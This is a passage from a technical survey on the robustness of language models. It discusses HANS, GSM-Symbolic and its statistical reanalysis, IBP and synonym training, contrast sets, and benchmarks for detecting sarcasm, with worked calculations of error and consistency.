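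McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data. MNLI contains 2,158 training examples that support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the first sentence contains a negation and the second does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can label these correctly by treating negation as a sign of contradiction, and still apply the heuristic to other examples.

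They then added 30,000 new sentence pairs from the HANS templates to the training data, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100 percent. To check whether it had only learned the templates, they repeated the training without some of them. On one omitted type, where a relative clause such as "who the tourists saw" creates the overlap, accuracy was 84 percent, up from 18 with ordinary training. But when they omitted the passive sentences that do imply the active version, BERT's accuracy on these fell from 100 percent to zero. The training data still contained passives with the opposite label, and BERT had apparently learned a new shortcut, that nothing follows from a passive sentence.

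### Many sentences, few patterns

HANS has 5,000 sentence pairs on which the lexical overlap heuristic fails, but they come from only five templates. BERT's accuracy on these templates was 0, 0, 18, 25 and 39 percent. The average of 16 percent therefore depends heavily on which templates McCoy and colleagues chose.

The standard error of an average, roughly the amount by which it would typically vary from sample to sample, makes this precise. If the 5,000 pairs were independent, it would be

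√(0.164 × 0.836 / 5,000) ≈ 0.5 percentage points

If the five templates are a sample of the many possible patterns with overlapping words, the calculation has to use the spread between templates, which has a standard deviation of 16.8 points:

16.8 / √5 ≈ 7.5 percentage points

A test with only about 24 independent pairs would have an error of that size. Adding templates would reduce the error, but adding names and verbs to the slots would hardly change it. BERT's score is so far below 50 percent that the conclusion about the heuristic still holds, but a difference of five points between two models on a test like this might disappear with other templates.

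A template test can be very precise about the patterns it includes. BERT scored zero on 1,000 pairs in which the subject and object swap places, so there is no doubt that it fails on that pattern. Testing how it would do on the constructions people actually use requires varied, natural text.

### GSM-Symbolic: school problems with new numbers

A template can also calculate a new correct answer for each version. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, did this with 100 problems from GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems mentioned earlier. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, and the model has to give the price of a 60-minute call. For starting price *a*, later price *b* and *n* minutes, the answer is

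10 × *a* + (*n* − 10) × *b*

or $31 in this case. Changing the numbers changes the answer in a known way, so the test is label-changing but nobody has to judge the labels.

The researchers generated 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models, all of which newer models have since surpassed. They also added clauses to make the problems harder. If the price per minute of the call drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the answer becomes $24, and adding a 25 percent discount on bills above $10 lowers it to $18. In another variant, called NoOp, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the models.

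| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In one NoOp problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and the much smaller Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning formally.

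In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) reanalysed the published figures and disputed much of this. One target was the claim that scores vary surprisingly between versions. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy over the 50 sets had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. If each answer were an independent draw with an 82 percent chance of success, sets of 100 questions would vary by slightly more:

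√(0.82 × 0.18 / 100) ≈ 3.8 percentage points

So the variation is no larger than chance would produce, but it still implies that changing the names and numbers often decided whether Phi-3.5-mini solved a problem. If the model had always solved the same 82 templates and always failed the other 18, it would have scored exactly 82 on every set. The reanalysis attributes the variation to arithmetic slips, which it does not count as failures of reasoning.

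Another objection concerns the ranges of the numbers. In the one template that Mirzadeh and colleagues print in full, the total number of toys runs from 100 to 500, compared with 62 in the original problem. Models make more addition errors with larger numbers. Based on a separate addition test, the ICLR Blogposts article estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would carry out all three operations correctly 82.1 percent of the time with the published ranges and 86.6 percent with smaller ones. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's full 5.9-point drop from the original problems. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated difference is only 0.8 points. These estimates rest on a single template, and Mirzadeh and colleagues maintain that the models remain accurate at arithmetic within the ranges they used.

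The drop is also less certain than it looks, because each original score comes from only 100 questions. A model that scores 88 out of 100 could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 80 to 93 percent. When the reanalysis accounted for this, three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. Together, the models gave weak evidence of a decline.

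In reply, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results "would likewise be statistically non-significant" under these assumptions. They had treated each model's score on the original 100 questions as exact and tested only whether the new scores differed from it. They add that extensive statistical testing would contribute little to their paper's main focus. That is a weak defence of the claim that models do worse when only the names and numbers change, because the claim is statistical.

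The result for irrelevant clauses held up in the reanalysis, where every model did significantly worse than on the original problems. Some of the labels are disputable, though. One problem gives the prices of loaves and muffins and has the model work out how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of each. The official answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably take the "if" as an instruction to subtract it. The kiwi problem does not have this ambiguity. Mirzadeh and colleagues also put eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant clause, in the prompt, but this did not restore the lost accuracy for the models in their main comparison. The drop was much smaller for o1-preview than for the small open models, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current model would make this mistake.

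### Which failures persist in newer models

In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) criticise CheckList because its templates limit variety. They had GPT-4o make small edits of specified kinds to existing test examples, and people then checked the results. The edits include typos, changes of grammar such as turning "Bob sued Bill" into "Bill sued Bob", and several kinds of negation, such as "seldom afraid", "fearless" and "not unafraid". The models they tested include GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem before answering, and the older GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5.

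Overall, fluent changes of syntax or style hurt performance more than random corruption such as swapped letters, and negation was especially harmful. Larger models were more robust only to surface edits. On some tasks, reasoning models were less robust than ordinary ones. The weaknesses that HANS and CheckList exposed in 2019 and 2020 therefore persisted in 2025, but were milder than the near-total failures of the early systems.

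The way Otmakhova and colleagues measure robustness probably exaggerates the effect of negation. Their score is the percentage of examples on which a model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right after the edit. A typo leaves the question the same, so either change suggests that the model depends on the spelling. Negation can create a different question, which may simply be harder or easier. A model that answers 80 percent of both versions correctly, with unrelated mistakes, would change on

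2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent

of the examples without being any worse at negation. Real mistakes are probably related to some extent, which would make the figure lower.

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, are more optimistic. They tested nine open models on six datasets under 24 conditions that keep the meaning, including paraphrases, stray characters and different solved examples in the prompt. They counted a model as consistent on a question only if all 24 answers agreed. Accuracy explained 92.4 percent of the variation in consistency. On IMDB film reviews, where every model was 95 to 97 percent accurate, consistency ranged from 81 to 94 percent. It would have been 33 to 54 percent if the errors had fallen at random.

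Accuracy and consistency are partly related by definition, because a model that is always right is also always consistent. Models can also easily be more consistent than random errors would predict, since real errors tend to cluster on hard questions. But accuracy doesn't fully determine consistency. Two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, were one point apart in accuracy on a set of yes/no reading questions, but one was consistent on 78 percent of them and the other on 56 percent.

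The two papers are compatible, because Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used no edits that change the meaning, such as negation.

The programming tests in *Small Edits, Big Consequences* suggest that models also still rely on familiar material. Templates can reduce this problem by supplying new names and numbers, but the sentences in HANS and CheckList have been public for years. Newer models may have trained on them, so a high score on the original files is now hard to interpret. BERT failed on passive sentences when its HANS training left them out, which suggests that a new test needs new sentence patterns as well as new words.

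## Training experiments: does word-level robustness carry over to negation and sarcasm?

Training a network for IBP certificates could improve or worsen its handling of negation, even though the certificates don't cover inserted words. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tested this by training small networks with and without IBP and evaluating both on negated, mixed and sarcastic reviews. IBP had no consistent effect. Chen and colleagues trained larger models on synonyms and tested them on antonyms, and found that training on random synonyms made the models less responsive to antonyms.

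### The networks and the tests

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska used convolutional networks, LSTMs, networks with self-attention and fully connected networks. A fully connected network has a separate weight for every number at every word position, so what it learns about "not" as the fourth word does not carry over to "not" as the eighth. Each network has three layers and about 40,000 weights, thousands of times fewer than BERT, and reads exactly 25 words. The researchers cut longer reviews and padded shorter ones to fit. They trained 20 networks of each design on SST-2, which shows how much the results vary between training runs.

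They tested the networks on sentences from templates. These are the examples they print, with the slots filled in:

| Phenomenon | Sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow negation | This horror movie is not very bad. | positive |
| Shallow negation | It is false that this horror movie is very good. | negative |
| Mixed sentiment | Despite Uma Thurman acted well, this comedy movie is very boring. | negative |
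| Mixed sentiment | A very poor plot for a very good movie. | positive |
| Sarcasm | Starring Bruce Willis I'd prefer to die rather than watching this thriller movie. | negative |
| Sarcasm | Please throw this very long horror movie into the ocean, and thank me later. | negative |

The sarcasm sentences are odd choices, since neither starts with praise that the rest reverses. "I'd prefer to die" is an exaggerated complaint, and a reader who took it literally would still get the label right. Both sentences are also negative, so if the other sarcasm templates are like them, a program that always answers "negative" would get a perfect score.

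Some of the experiments used a second test set, from *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification* (Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2019). It contains sentences that strong classifiers had got wrong, marked for 18 phenomena including negation and sarcasm.

### Why normally trained networks score below 50 percent on negation

On ordinary SST-2 reviews, the four designs averaged between 89.6 and 91.0 percent. On the negation templates, the fully connected and convolutional networks both averaged 40.3 percent, the LSTMs 47.7 and the self-attention networks 47.9. On mixed sentiment and sarcasm, the averages were between 46.8 and 55.8 percent.

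If half the test sentences are positive, a network that scores clearly below 50 percent must be responding to a cue that suggests the wrong label. That cue is probably the opinion word, since "bad" appears in a sentence labelled positive and "good" in one labelled negative. A network that always followed the opinion word would get every sentence from the two printed negation templates wrong.

The actual scores are much closer to 50 than to zero. Suppose a network follows the opinion word on a share *q* of the sentences and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then

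(1 − *q*) / 2

An accuracy of 40.3 percent corresponds to *q* = 19 percent, and 47.9 percent to only 4 percent. A network could also reach the same average by getting some templates right and others consistently wrong. For example, "false" is a disapproving word, so a network that just adds up approving and disapproving words might label "It is false that this horror movie is very good" correctly. The low scores show that the small networks had not learned negation, but they are only weak evidence that the opinion word decided the answer.

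### What IBP training changed

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska used IBP only on the fully connected and convolutional networks. They let every number in a word vector shift by up to ε, with ε set to 0.001 or 0.01. Each cell in the table gives the average accuracy of 20 networks, in percent, for normal training, IBP with ε = 0.001 and IBP with ε = 0.01, in that order.

| Test | Fully connected | Convolutional |
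|---|---|---|
| Negation, templates | 40.3 / 38.5 / 42.5 | 37.5 / 49.5 / 47.2 |
| Negation, outside sentences | 63.0 / 64.6 / 61.5 | 45.5 / 50.8 / 43.2 |
| Mixed sentiment, templates | 47.1 / 29.2 / 28.2 | 47.6 / 54.0 / 44.9 |
| Mixed sentiment, outside sentences | 69.8 / 72.1 / 70.7 | 55.1 / 45.9 / 55.1 |
| Sarcasm, templates | 51.4 / 43.3 / 44.1 | 48.0 / 63.5 / 16.5 |
| Sarcasm, outside sentences | 71.3 / 55.8 / 52.2 | 30.7 / 57.8 / 15.9 |

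IBP has a higher average than normal training in 10 of the 24 comparisons and a lower one in 13, with one tie. Over all its tests, the fully connected design lost about 7 points on average with IBP, and the convolutional design gained about 1. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska describe the IBP networks as comparable to the normal ones, when not worse, which leaves out the cases where IBP helped.

The clearest gain is on the negation templates, where IBP raised the convolutional networks' accuracy from 37.5 to 49.5 percent, a difference the paper marks as statistically significant. But a network would score about the same by guessing or by always giving the same answer, so IBP may only have weakened a misleading response to the opinion word. On the outside sentences, accuracy rose 5 points with the smaller ε and fell 2 points with the larger one, and both changes are within the spread between individual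 networks.

The clearest loss is on mixed sentiment, where the fully connected networks fell from 47.1 to 29.2 percent with the smaller ε. But on the outside sentences, the same kind of network did slightly better with IBP than without it, so the loss may come from how IBP networks respond to a few particular templates. Training 20 networks doesn't rule this out, because they are all tested on the same sentences. As with HANS, the average could change a lot with other templates.

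On sarcasm, the fully connected networks scored 7 to 19 points lower with IBP on both test sets. This would be the best evidence of harm if the labels were balanced. But if most of the sentences are negative, the drop could mean only that IBP made the networks answer "positive" more often.

The convolutional results give some reason to suspect this. With ε = 0.001, these networks averaged 63.5 percent on the sarcasm templates, with a standard deviation of 39.6 points between networks. For scores between 0 and 100 with that average, the largest possible standard deviation is

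√(0.635 × 0.365) ≈ 48 points

A spread so close to the maximum means many of the networks scored near 0 or near 100. This would happen if nearly all the sentences had the same label and each network gave nearly all of them the same answer. The test would then measure which answer a network favours rather than whether it recognises sarcasm.

Even the baseline results for normally trained networks vary within the paper. The convolutional networks average 37.5 percent on the negation templates in this comparison but 40.3 percent elsewhere. With 20 networks per group and standard deviations of about one point, chance differences between training runs would rarely produce a gap that large, so something else about the setup probably changed. The convolutional results for mixed sentiment on the outside sentences are also identical for normal training and ε = 0.01, to four decimal places in both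 the average and the spread, which may be a copying error.

The small size of ε limits the experiment more than any of these problems. The embedding has a diameter of about 3.17, so even the larger ε, 0.01, is only 0.3 percent of that. For another word to fall inside the allowed region, all 50 numbers in its vector would have to lie within 0.01 of the original's. Few words, if any, are likely to have such close neighbours. The boxes used by Jia and colleagues, by contrast, contained every listed substitute. The networks here were trained to withstand only tiny shifts of the word vectors, so it isn't clear that they would keep their answer when "film" replaces "movie". But a larger ε would have lowered ordinary accuracy, which fell as ε rose in a separate experiment with 30 fully connected networks.

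The data therefore support the claim that this kind of IBP training does not reliably help with negation, mixed opinions or sarcasm. They do not support the stronger claim that robust training makes a network worse at handling them, and they do not show what training on realistic substitution lists would do.

### Training on examples of the phenomenon

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also tried a more direct approach, adding examples of a phenomenon to the training data. They took the examples from the outside sentences and tested the retrained networks on the templates. The table gives average accuracy in percent before and after. An asterisk marks differences the paper reports as statistically significant.

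| Design | Negation | Mixed sentiment | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 40.3 → 40.6 | 47.1 → 49.1 | 51.4 → 53.0 |
| Convolutional | 40.3 → 42.5 | 49.9 → 52.7 | 46.8 → 46.8 |
| LSTM | 47.7 → 63.9* | 51.1 → 63.6* | 55.8 → 48.1* |
| Self-attention | 47.9 → 59.5* | 54.9 → 56.2 | 52.4 → 62.4* |

The LSTMs gained 16 points on negation, and the self-attention networks gained almost 12. Since the training examples and the templates come from different sources, these networks must have learned something that carries over to new wordings. But the gains are modest compared with BERT's nearly perfect score on HANS after training on sentences from the templates used to build HANS.

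The other two designs hardly improved, perhaps because of how they combine words. The convolutional networks process three words at a time. "Not very bad" fits into one such window, but "false" and "good" are seven words apart in "false that this horror movie is very good". A later layer can combine the windows, but it has to learn the connection separately for different positions. The fully connected networks have to do this even for "not very bad".

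The researchers had only about 500 to 1,000 examples of each phenomenon, compared with about 112,000 ordinary training texts, so they repeated the examples many times. Repeating them 500 times helped none of the networks. Repeating them 750 times produced the gains in the table, but at 1,000 times or more the networks did about as badly as before. At 750 repetitions, the copies could outnumber the ordinary texts by more than six to one.

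This narrow range is a reason for caution. If the researchers chose the number of repetitions by looking at the test results, as their account suggests, the method would probably produce smaller gains on a new test. The drop in the LSTMs' sarcasm score also shows that adding examples can make performance worse.

A separate experiment with 30 networks used some sentences from the outside set for training and others for testing, and it gave a less favorable estimate. Accuracy on the unseen negated sentences rose from 49.2 to 54.9 percent, while accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 90.4 to 88.4 percent.

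The paper concludes that semantic robustness can improve performance where networks with word-level robustness fail. Its experiments don't compare the two methods cleanly, because the LSTMs and self-attention networks, which learned from the added examples, were never trained with IBP. The convolutional networks were trained with each method, and IBP gave the better score on the negation templates, 49.5 percent compared with 42.5, though neither score is better than guessing.

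### How much BERT's advantage depends on the test

BERT, fine-tuned on SST-2, reached 90 percent accuracy on ordinary reviews, about the same as the small networks. It did far better than they did on the templates, by more than 30 points on negation. The next table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of two networks that were not pretrained on a large collection of general text: the small fully connected network and a much deeper LSTM that also reached 90 percent on SST-2. The LSTM's figures appear to come from the outside sentences too.

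| Phenomenon | BERT, templates | BERT, outside sentences | Fully connected, outside sentences | Deep LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 79.3 | 85.5 | 63.0 | 57.9 |
| Mixed sentiment | 69.7 | 60.2 | 69.8 | 66.8 |
| Sarcasm | about 84.5 | 71.1 | 71.3 | 70.0 |

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska used the deep LSTM to test whether BERT's advantage comes from its depth or from its earlier training on general text. They suspect that the earlier training matters much more, but say they cannot draw a definite conclusion. BERT leads the deep LSTM by almost 28 points on negation, which fits this view. But on the outside sentences, BERT is no better than the fully connected network at sarcasm and almost 10 points worse on mixed sentiment. The paper's claim that earlier training lets BERT considerably outperform shallow networks on these phenomena is therefore well supported only for negation.

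The BERT figures have no measure of spread because they come from a single model, as fine-tuning many copies would have taken too much compute. The researchers also attached classifiers at different depths of BERT. Accuracy rose strongly with depth on ordinary reviews and slightly on negation, but showed no clear relation to depth on mixed sentiment or sarcasm.

### Synonym training and antonyms

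Chen and colleagues provide better evidence that robust training can do harm, because their models are larger and the training uses real words. Like SAFER, they randomly swapped words for listed neighbours during training. They found a trade-off between synonym and antonym attacks on MNLI, and also on QQP, which contains pairs of questions that may be duplicates, and MRPC, which contains pairs of sentences that may be paraphrases. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded after normal training and after this synonym training.

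| Data | Model | Synonym attacks: normal / synonym training | Antonym attacks: normal / synonym training |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | BERT | 21.2 / 4.8 | 44.9 / 50.1 |
| QQP | RoBERTa | 18.9 / 4.9 | 40.5 / 46.1 |
| MRPC | BERT | 8.2 / 3.2 | 67.8 / 77.2 |
| SNLI | BERT | 27.5 / 4.2 | 69.9 / 72.1 |

The effect goes in the same direction every time, but its size ranges from about 2 points on SNLI to 11 for RoBERTa on MNLI. It also depended on batch size, the number of examples the model processed before each update of its weights. Smaller batches gave more protection against synonyms and less against antonyms, which Chen and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the synonym versions.

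An experiment in their appendix comes closest to the question about negation. They added a negation to a verb, turning "I can do it" into "I can't do it", or removed one. Synonym training made these attacks more successful on QQP, but they found no significant trade-off on MNLI, even though the trade-off with antonyms was clear there. One possible reason is that a model learns from many MNLI examples to associate negation with contradiction, as McCoy and colleagues noticed, and this association may remain after synonym training. Whatever the reason, a model that becomes less responsive to antonyms does not necessarily become less responsive to "not".

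The harm also depends on the training method. Chen and colleagues included A2T, a form of adversarial training that looks for synonym swaps that fool the model. For BERT on MNLI, it lowered the success rate of synonym attacks from 36.6 to 21.7 percent but barely changed that of antonym attacks, which went from 57.5 to 56.5 percent. On QQP, the success rate of antonym attacks on BERT fell from 44.9 to 36.3 percent. For RoBERTa, it rose by 1 to 2 points on both tasks. These results come from single runs, but they make it hard to argue that protection against synonym attacks always reduces sensitivity to meaning. A2T protected the models less than random synonym training did, so perhaps sensitivity drops only when training pushes hard enough towards unchanged answers.

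Synonym training may do less harm than the scores suggest, because not every antonym swap changes the correct answer. In an example from Chen and colleagues, changing "great" to "bad" in "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" does not affect whether "we should have some outdoor activities" follows. A model that keeps its answer here is right, but the attack is still recorded as a success. If synonym training makes a model more likely to keep its answer in such cases, the model gets a worse score even though it is correct more often. People would need to check the labels of the successful attacks to find out how often this happens.

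### Training for both kinds of change

The remedy from Chen and colleagues adds a term to the loss that depends on distances inside the model. Let *d*_syn be the distance between the model's representation of the original text and that of a synonym version, and *d*_ant the corresponding distance for an antonym version. In the variant that generally worked best, the added term is

max(0, *d*_syn + *m* − *d*_ant)

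where the margin *m* is how much further away the antonym version should be. They obtained the best results with *m* = 1, on a scale where distances run from 0 to 1. If the synonym version is 0.2 away and the antonym version 0.6, the term is 0.2 + 1 − 0.6 = 0.6. Training can reduce it by moving the synonym version closer or the antonym version further away, and it reaches zero only when the distances are 0 and 1.

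This had a larger effect on QQP than on MNLI. For BERT on QQP, the success rate of antonym attacks fell from 44.9 percent with normal training to 16.2 percent, and the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 21.2 to 15.7 percent. Accuracy on unaltered questions stayed at about 91 percent. In a two-dimensional plot of the representations of 500 MNLI examples, both the synonym and the antonym versions lay close to the originals after normal or synonym training. After training on both kinds of swap, the antonym versions lay further away.

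The training and the attack both took their antonyms from WordNet, so the result may partly reflect the model's familiarity with those word pairs. The published tests of this remedy don't include added or removed negations, so it is unclear whether a model that learns to separate "difference" from "sameness" also gets better at separating "can" from "can't".

Not all later defences against synonym attacks have adopted this idea. Bouri and Saoud, for example, still aim only for robustness to swaps that should leave the label unchanged.

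No one appears to have directly replicated the synonym and antonym experiments on larger models. The closest recent evidence is from *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, which recommends training models to stay steady under harmless noise and adapt when an edit changes the task. In its programming tests, the three variants optimised for reasoning were less likely than their ordinary counterparts to adapt when a single changed word altered the task. BERT showed a similar insensitivity after synonym training, but the cause may be different, since the programming tests compared finished models that differ in much more than their exposure to synonyms.

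## Sentences written or collected by people: sarcasm and mixed opinions

A template can produce negation because adding "not" to "the movie was good" reverses the verdict. Editing a sentence can't produce sarcasm in the same way, because sarcasm depends on the situation. In an example from *CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026), a programmer accidentally undoes most of a day's work, and a teammate sighs, "Well, that went... great." After a successful launch, the same words would be sincere praise.

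Readers recognise sarcasm by comparing what someone says with what they would expect that person to think, which often requires knowledge that isn't in the text. The satirical headline "NASA Now Almost Positive Mars Is Rocky" is a joke only to people who know that this was never in doubt. *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (2025) describes a small test from 2023 in which ChatGPT took the headline as sincere. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska deliberately left out texts that depend on outside knowledge, such as "This movie is another Vietnam". This makes the labels more reliable but removes much of what makes sarcasm difficult.

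The signals of sarcasm also vary between communities and can be missing from written text. According to *The Register Gap* (2026), a switch from Standard English to Pidgin can mark sarcasm in Nigeria, which English-only test sets don't capture. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025), adding sound to text and video raised the F1 score from 67.4 to 74.7 on one collection and from 64.6 to 73.3 on another. F1 is high only if a system finds most of the sarcastic remarks and raises few false alarms. Some errors on written transcripts may therefore be unavoidable.

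### Sentences that four classifiers got wrong

Barnes and colleagues looked for difficult sentences in existing collections. They trained four classifiers on each of six English datasets of news, tweets, other short posts, and reviews of hotels, films and products. Three were neural networks, including BERT, and the fourth used only which words a sentence contains. All four classifiers got the same 1,113 of the 7,162 test sentences wrong.

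The researchers marked the linguistic phenomena in these sentences and judged the sentiment again without relying on the recorded label. They removed 277 sentences whose labels were clearly incorrect, which left 836. The table shows some of the categories, with examples from the researchers' guidelines. Its counts appear to include the 277 removed sentences. The last two columns give the accuracy of two versions of BERT on the final set, in percent.

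| Category | Example | Sentences | BERT trained on sentences | BERT trained on phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentiment | The president will hold a talk tomorrow. | 214 | 37.6 | 42.6 |
| Mixed | The plot was nice, but a little slow. | 185 | 21.2 | 26.5 |
| Non-standard spelling | It was awesoooome. | 180 | 40.3 | 43.5 |
| Idiom | It's not my cup of tea. | 132 | 13.7 | 23.1 |
| Negation | It was not good. | 97 | 23.9 | 38.6 |
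| World knowledge | It was 2 hours from the beach. | 81 | 14.9 | 21.6 |
| Sarcasm or irony | I love it when people yell at me first thing in the morning. | 58 | 20.8 | 18.8 |

The counts show how common each phenomenon is among the failures, but not how difficult it is. Sarcasm may be near the bottom only because few of the original sentences are sarcastic. Measuring difficulty also requires looking at the sentences the classifiers got right, as Barnes and colleagues did for negation. Among sentences with a negation, the negation did not apply to the words that expressed the opinion in 80 percent of those classified correctly, but in only 25 percent of those classified incorrectly. The classifiers had apparently learned to ignore most negations, which works well when most negations are irrelevant. This may also be why BERT did so much better on negation in real film reviews than in the CheckList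 templates.

Mixed opinions are difficult because a single label has to summarise two judgements. If the judgements concern different things, such as the plot and the acting, a classifier can label each one separately. Two opposing judgements of the same thing are harder to separate. About 45 percent of the mixed sentences were labelled "neutral" and most of the rest positive or negative, so a classifier can't just learn that mixed means neutral. It has to identify which opinion the writer considers more important. Nearly a third of the sentences contain a clause with "but", and Barnes and colleagues suggest splitting these.

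### What a score on selected failures means

A classifier that helped to select the sentences scores zero on those from its own dataset, because they were chosen from the ones it got wrong. Almost any change to the classifier will raise that score, even if it is no better overall. Suppose half of the selected sentences are borderline cases that the classifier gets right in half of its training runs, and it always gets the rest wrong. Training the same classifier again would then raise its score from 0 to about 25 percent.

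This affects the table's comparison of two versions of BERT, both trained on SST film reviews, one on 8,544 whole sentences and the other on 155,019 labelled phrases. The phrase version scored 31.1 percent on the whole set and the sentence version 23.0. But the sentence version was one of the models used in the selection, so it was bound to fail on the 361 sentences from SST, as Barnes and colleagues acknowledge. Its 23.0 percent corresponds to about 40 percent on the sentences from the other datasets. On the ordinary SST test, the phrase version was only 2.1 points better.

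Training on phrases helped a lot with negation, where the meaning depends on how neighbouring words combine, but not with sarcasm. Accuracy on sarcasm fell only slightly, from 20.8 to 18.8 percent, which corresponds to 10 and 9 correct answers out of 48.

A low score on this set also doesn't show that a model usually fails on sarcasm, because the set excludes every sarcastic sentence that at least one of the four classifiers got right. Scores also depend on the number of possible labels. The SST film reviews had five labels and the hotel reviews had four, and in both datasets calling a "strong positive" sentence "positive" counted as an error. That probably helps explain why La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's BERT, which chose between two labels, got 71 percent of the sarcastic sentences right.

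Selecting the sentences that classifiers fail on also picks up labeling mistakes, because a classifier that answers correctly is marked wrong when the label is wrong. The 277 mislabeled sentences are about 4 percent of all the test sentences but 25 percent of those that all four classifiers "failed". Without the second check, they would have stayed in the difficult test set, and wrong answers to them would have been scored as correct.

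### Contrast sets

Experts can also write difficult examples without looking at any model's answers. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that the people who build a test edit some of its examples slightly so that the correct answer changes. In one negative film review, the writer "was extremely tolerant" and "felt quite sick by the end". The edited version replaces "tolerant" with "amused" and "sick" with "happy", and its correct label is positive.

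An original and its edited versions form a contrast set. A model is consistent on the set only if it labels every version correctly. A program that answers "positive" to everything has 50 percent accuracy on pairs of opposite reviews, but its consistency is zero. Measuring consistency therefore detects this program, which passed the tests of word-level robustness and could also pass those of semantic robustness.

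Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets. On IMDB film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8 percent on the originals to 84.2 percent on the edited versions, and its consistency was 77.8 percent. People scored 94.3 percent on the originals and 93.9 percent on the edited versions, but they were the researchers themselves, tested on one another's edits. The largest decline of the ten was on DROP, which contains questions that require arithmetic on facts from a passage. The model's score there fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and its consistency was 39.0 percent.

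On the film reviews, BERT was wrong on 6.2 percent of the originals and 15.8 percent of the edited versions. These add up to 22.0 percent, almost exactly the share of pairs on which it was inconsistent, so it almost never got both versions of a review wrong. Because the two versions have opposite labels, and there are only two labels, getting exactly one right means giving both the same answer. BERT therefore kept its answer on roughly one review in five although the correct label had changed, an error Chen and colleagues call obstinacy.

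Contrast sets avoid the bias of selecting examples that one model gets wrong, but they take a lot of work. Three people needed about 70 hours to write and check 588 edited film reviews. Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can reveal a fault but can't show that a model has none, because nobody can write every relevant edit. The film review edits they print mostly swap approving and disapproving words, such as "greatest" and "most horrendous". The word counter could classify many of these correctly, so good results on them are only weak evidence about sarcasm.

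### Large language models and sarcasm

In *SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), eleven large language models did worse than smaller models fine-tuned to detect sarcasm. Those large models are now old. Some more recent tests also cover the speaker's feelings or the type of sarcasm.

Chun and colleagues wrote 300 short scenes with indirect remarks, 60 of them sarcastic or ironic. Three students read each scene and chose the speaker's main emotion from a list of eight. The majority choice counted as the correct answer, and an expert decided when all three differed. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3, did the same task. On the sarcastic scenes, the models averaged 15.2 percent accuracy, barely above the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. The students matched the final answer 64.4 percent of the time.

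That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the students' own choices determined the answers. When three students chose three different emotions, one of them still matched the final answer, so their average could not fall below 33 percent. The paper's main comparison uses a human figure of 54 percent, but that is the share of scenes in which exactly two students agreed, not an accuracy. A fairer figure is the rate at which two students chose the same emotion, about 32 percent over all 300 scenes. The models matched the final answer in 20 percent, counting as wrong the 11.6 percent of responses that the scoring program could not read. People still did better, but by much less than the first comparison suggests.

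The task also doesn't show whether the models noticed the sarcasm. For the teammate's remark about the lost work, the correct answer is "sadness", so a model that recognised the sarcasm but answered "anger" would be marked wrong. Ten times across the whole test, a model answered "sarcasm", which isn't on the list, and the researchers changed this to "disgust".

*Sarc7* (2025) has a similar limitation. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sorted sarcasm into seven types. Without examples in the prompt, their F1 scores averaged over the types were only 21 to 30. But a model can confuse two types of sarcasm and still understand that the speaker doesn't mean the words literally.

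### Too much sarcasm or too little?

Models miss sarcasm and also label sincere text as sarcastic. In the 2023 test with satirical and ordinary headlines, ChatGPT recognised 28 of the 50 sarcastic headlines and wrongly called 7 of the 50 sincere ones sarcastic, so most of its errors were missed sarcasm. *Commander-GPT* (2025), which covers posts with text and images, gives examples of prompted models that read mock concern as sincere. *(RSA)^2* (2025) describes a bias towards literal interpretations when models choose the meaning of an ironic remark from four options.

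GPT-4 seems to have made the opposite error in *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (2025). Its accuracy on the "pol-bal" comments was about 70 percent and its F1 about 75. If half the comments are sarcastic, as the name suggests, and the F1 is for the sarcastic ones, these figures imply that GPT-4 found about 90 percent of the sarcastic comments but called about half of the sincere ones sarcastic.

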